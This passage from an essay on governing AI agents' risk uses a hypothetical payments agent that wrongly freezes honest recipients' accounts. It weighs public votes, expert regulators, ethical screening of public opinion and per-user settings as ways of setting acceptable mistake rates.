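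Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would forbid too much. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, so a single objector could ban all driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, proposed a weaker condition, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Someone who receives payments and also uses payment agents might gain more from the reduction in fraud than she loses from the risk of having her account frozen. Someone who gets no protection from these agents could reasonably object, even if most people had voted to allow them.

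A vote on the average risk can also hide who bears it. Suppose the agent recalls 20,000 payments a year, and 1,000 of those recalls freeze the accounts of honest people. If 10 million people receive payments from the agent's users, the average risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which a majority might accept. But suppose 800 of the 1,000 mistakes affect a group of 500,000 people who receive irregular payments from abroad. Their risk is 1 in 625, while everyone else's is 1 in 47,500. The majority would get most of the protection from fraud, while this small group would suffer most of the mistaken freezes.

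Giving voters the full figures might not help, because the majority could still prefer the arrangement, but a separate risk limit for each group would. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk thresholds for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Defenders of public control can accept such protections, just as democracies accept constitutional rights. They can also point out that a company or regulator might overlook the 500,000 people, whereas a public process gives them a chance to speak.

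### Whether public fears are mistakes

Critics of public control doubt that people's judgements of risk deserve this much authority. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that people who feel strongly about a bad outcome tend to ignore how likely it is. He calls this *probability neglect*. In an experiment reported in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. To avoid a possible painful electric shock, people would typically pay $7 at 1 percent and only $10 at 99 percent.

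Sunstein also argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, so one well-publicised accident can lead them to demand rules out of proportion to the risk. He wants expert agencies to compare the costs and benefits of regulation and to have some protection from short-lived panics. He thinks a democratic government should respect people's values without adopting their factual mistakes.

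Paul Slovic, whose rating studies separated dread from expected deaths, thinks that the experts' measures of risk contain values too. In one of his examples, accidental deaths in US coal mining between 1950 and 1970 fell per million tons of coal but rose per thousand miners, so whether mining became safer depends on which measure an analyst uses. The same could happen with the payments agent. If use of the agent doubles while its mistakes per payment fall by a third, it freezes a third more accounts by mistake. The developer could truthfully report that the agent had become more reliable even though it was harming more recipients.

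Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues took the argument further in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book. They argue that people's fears express their views of how society should work, as in the cultural theory of Douglas and Wildavsky. People who distrust large companies will notice different dangers from people who resent regulation. If experts call someone's fears irrational, they may be overruling her values while claiming only to correct her facts. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that culture may explain why someone holds a false belief, but the belief is still false.

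A survey about the payments agent could partly separate factual errors from value judgments. Researchers could ask people how often they think the agent freezes an honest recipient's account, tell them the audited rate, and ask for their opinion again. If someone guessed one recall in two and drops her objection when she learns the rate is one in 20, she was mistaken about a fact. Someone who still objects may think that no machine should accuse people of fraud without first hearing their side. Better statistics would not resolve that objection, and a regulator would have to decide whether to respect it.

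The method has limits, because people do not always draw the same conclusion from the same facts. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan and colleagues gave people balanced information about nanotechnology, and those with different cultural values then disagreed more. An objection that survives new information could therefore still rest on a biased reading of it. For AI, the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues moderately supports Kahan's side, since personal values explained some, but not most, of the differences in people's views on regulation.

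### Authority and expertise

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Regulators answer to elected governments and can demand evidence that a company would not show the public. They can also bind every company at once, which would remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. Because regulators have no product to sell, they have less reason than a developer setting its own limit to convince themselves that whatever risk the latest product poses is acceptable.

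*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US policy, applies this thinking to the most capable models. Federal agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place.

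Koessler and colleagues describe how a regulator could turn an acceptable level of risk into a practical rule. It would first set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Next, it would map the steps by which a model could cause that harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Finally, it would require safeguards for any model that reached that level. It is hard to estimate the risk of events that have never happened, such as a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that thresholds for frontier AI inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, so regulators cannot simply adopt an existing one.

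Everyday mistakes are much easier to measure. If banks report every honest recipient whose account they freeze, 20,000 recalls are enough to estimate a 5 percent mistake rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A regulator could then set a limit of, say, 4 percent and check each year whether the agent meets it.

Choosing that limit still takes more than expertise. Suppose the developer could phone each recipient before a recall, for $5 a call, and that this would prevent half of the 1,000 mistakes. The calls would cost $100,000 and prevent $450,000 in losses to recipients, so requiring them is easy to justify. An additional check, at $40 per recall, would prevent another 300 mistakes. It would cost $800,000, about three times the $270,000 in losses it would prevent.

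Under the UK's nuclear rule, the developer would have to add the second check unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An accountant can calculate the ratio of three to one, but whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on how much more a loss imposed on a stranger should count than an expense for the company that imposed it. Regulators make such judgements all the time, often after hearing mainly from the companies they regulate, which can afford to answer every consultation. Surveys and panels could give regulators another source of advice on this narrower question.

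### When caution does harm

Strict limits protect people from an agent's mistakes but may also deprive them of its benefits. Sunstein argues that a rule of avoiding all serious risks gives no guidance, because the precautions carry risks of their own. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans were afraid to fly and drove long distances instead, although driving was the more dangerous, if more familiar, option. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,600 additional road deaths over the following year.

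Buchak's rule for deciding on behalf of others, which calls for the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, seems to give too little weight to such losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss her example of a driver who finds that her car's back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that caution always deserves this priority. A financial planner who is more cautious than his client may leave her without a comfortable retirement, and she can fairly complain that he denied her the chance of larger gains.

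If a regulator banned recalls in response to the 1,000 frozen accounts, recipients would avoid $900,000 in losses, but users would lose about $9.5 million to the 19,000 frauds that the agent would have stopped. The ban makes sense only if a dollar taken from an honest stranger matters more than ten times as much as a dollar lost to fraud. Some people may accept that tradeoff. Buchak's rule is still more persuasive here than in the financial planner case, because the planner's client bears the risk but also gets the gains, while most of the recipients whose accounts the banks froze got nothing in return.

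Compensation would change this calculation. If the developer paid $900 to each recipient affected by a wrongful freeze, the total cost would be $900,000 a year, less than a tenth of what users save. The recipients would no longer be subsidising the users' safety. But a payment that arrives a month later does not stop an eviction, so compensation would weaken the case for a strict limit but not remove it.

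### Public views after ethical scrutiny

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) rejects both a direct vote and rule by experts. A majority can be prejudiced, as majorities once were about the place of women. Leaving policy to philosophers would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Ethical theories conflict with one another, and philosophers also rely on intuitions that can change with the wording of a question.

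Savulescu and colleagues adapt the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. They apply the comparison to a whole society's views, in four steps.

The process begins with large surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries that discuss the question in more depth. Researchers then screen the answers. They discard preferences that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood, and check that the respondents understood the question and represent the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite prenatal diagnosis as an example. In surveys, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of women who receive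 the diagnosis do so. The two groups may not be comparable, because women who choose to be tested may differ from those who do not.

In the third step, a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public compares the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. The group gives a preference more weight when several theories support it. If a preference is wrong under most reasonable theories, the group drops it, however popular. Public opinion matters most when the theories conflict. Finally, the group's recommendation goes through the normal democratic process. Unlike Rawls, Savulescu and colleagues do not expect comparing preferences with theories to settle which theory is correct.

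Savulescu and colleagues apply their method to the choices people made in the Moral Machine. Visitors to the website slightly preferred to spare women over men, but the three main theories the researchers consider give no reason to do so. The theories give more support to the preference for saving more people. Utilitarians favour it because it does the most good. Contractualists ask what rule people would choose if they did not know their own place in the crash, and saving the larger group would give each of them a better chance of survival. Kantians may disagree because they object to sacrificing some people for the good of others. Since the theories are divided, the public's strong preference can count in favour of saving more people.

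For the payments agent, suppose surveys find two widespread opinions. Most people want the agent to have strong evidence before it freezes a stranger's account, and most also want it to be quicker to freeze the accounts of recipients with foreign names. Kantians would reject the second opinion because it treats honest people as suspects for their names, and contractualists would not agree to a rule that might single them out. The theories easily accommodate the first opinion. A utilitarian who counts everyone's losses equally would want at least a 65 percent probability of fraud before a freeze, and a Kantian might want something close to proof. Together, the theories rule out the user's preferred threshold of 2 percent, and public opinion could help choose a figure between 65 percent and near certainty.

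The method therefore gives the public a real but limited part in setting a numerical risk limit. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set procedure for cases in which some ethical theories support a widespread preference and others reject it, so two well-meaning groups using the method could reach different limits from the same survey. The screening can also miss problems. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine's results fairly robust, partly because people gave similar answers whether the dilemmas were shown as pictures or described in writing. But both versions offered the same two options, so comparing them could not show that many people who favour the young in a forced choice prefer equal treatment when it is offered.

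### A setting for each user

Perhaps nobody needs to choose one limit for everyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two models of an AI agent. It could be a proxy that copies its user's risk attitude, or a tool whose risk attitude the developer has fixed.

The choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. A financial adviser might secretly bet a cautious client's savings and win slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If she cares only about the money, she has lost nothing, but if she also cares about not gambling with her future, the adviser has still wronged her. A proxy suits someone who sees their caution as part of who they are, while a tool suits someone who only wants good results and may know less than the developer about how to get them.

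Developers can also combine the two. Clatterbuck and colleagues list options ranging from complete deference to the user to a single fixed setting for everybody. One option in between is a menu, like the retirement plans offered by the brokerage Charles Schwab. Schwab's illustration compares three portfolios between 1970 and 2014. A $10,000 investment grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one, but the worst loss was 14 percent in the first and 44 percent in the second. Customers can see how much more the riskier portfolios earned in the past, but none of the three holds only stocks.

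A payments agent could offer a similar menu of settings, showing how many interruptions and mistaken payments a typical user of each setting had last year. One user might want to approve every payment above $50, another only those above $1,000. Since each bears the loss from her own mistaken payments, a regulator has little reason to impose the same threshold on both.

Recalls are different because the user's setting determines how much risk a stranger faces. Savulescu and colleagues raise the same objection to letting people program their own self-driving cars, since many would choose to protect themselves and their families. If users could set the threshold for recalls, those who thought only of themselves would choose about 2 percent. The developer would therefore have to set a minimum, perhaps 65 percent, and let users raise it but not lower it.

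Personal settings reduce the number of questions society has to answer together, but somebody still has to set the minimum. The developer also keeps a lot of influence by choosing the default, because many users will never open the settings. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers' own risk attitudes deserve some weight, since developers share responsibility for what their agents do. That is a reason to let a developer be stricter than the minimum, but not to let it take extra risks with strangers' money.

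### When consultation serves as cover

A company could also use public input to deflect criticism of a decision it has already made. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public involvement by how much power they give citizens. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism, because officials can listen and then do as they planned. For example, a payments company might ask a panel which warning colour they prefer, then advertise that the public helped design its AI agent's safeguards.

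Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar problem with individual approval. When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was its safety driver. Investigators named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had switched off an automatic braking system, and the car alerted her just 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers of agents may likewise be tempted to request a user's approval at the last second, so that the user takes the blame.

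A public panel could end up in the same position. If its 500 members approve a 5 percent mistake rate, the company might tell a trader whose bank has frozen her account that society accepted the risk. But the panel's approval can at most make it reasonable to operate the agent at that rate. The panel cannot waive the trader's right to compensation, and it is not to blame if the true rate is 10 percent.

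Refusing to consult anyone would not solve the problem, because a company that decides in private does not need a consultation to justify its decision. The UK's experience with nuclear limits suggests a more useful response. Layfield's inquiry did not give the public control, but it led officials to publish figures that anyone could later compare with a plant's performance. The payments company could publish its proposed mistake rate before launch and consult people about it, including some whose accounts banks have wrongly frozen. It could also promise that if those consulted reject the rate, it will launch the agent without the power to recall payments.
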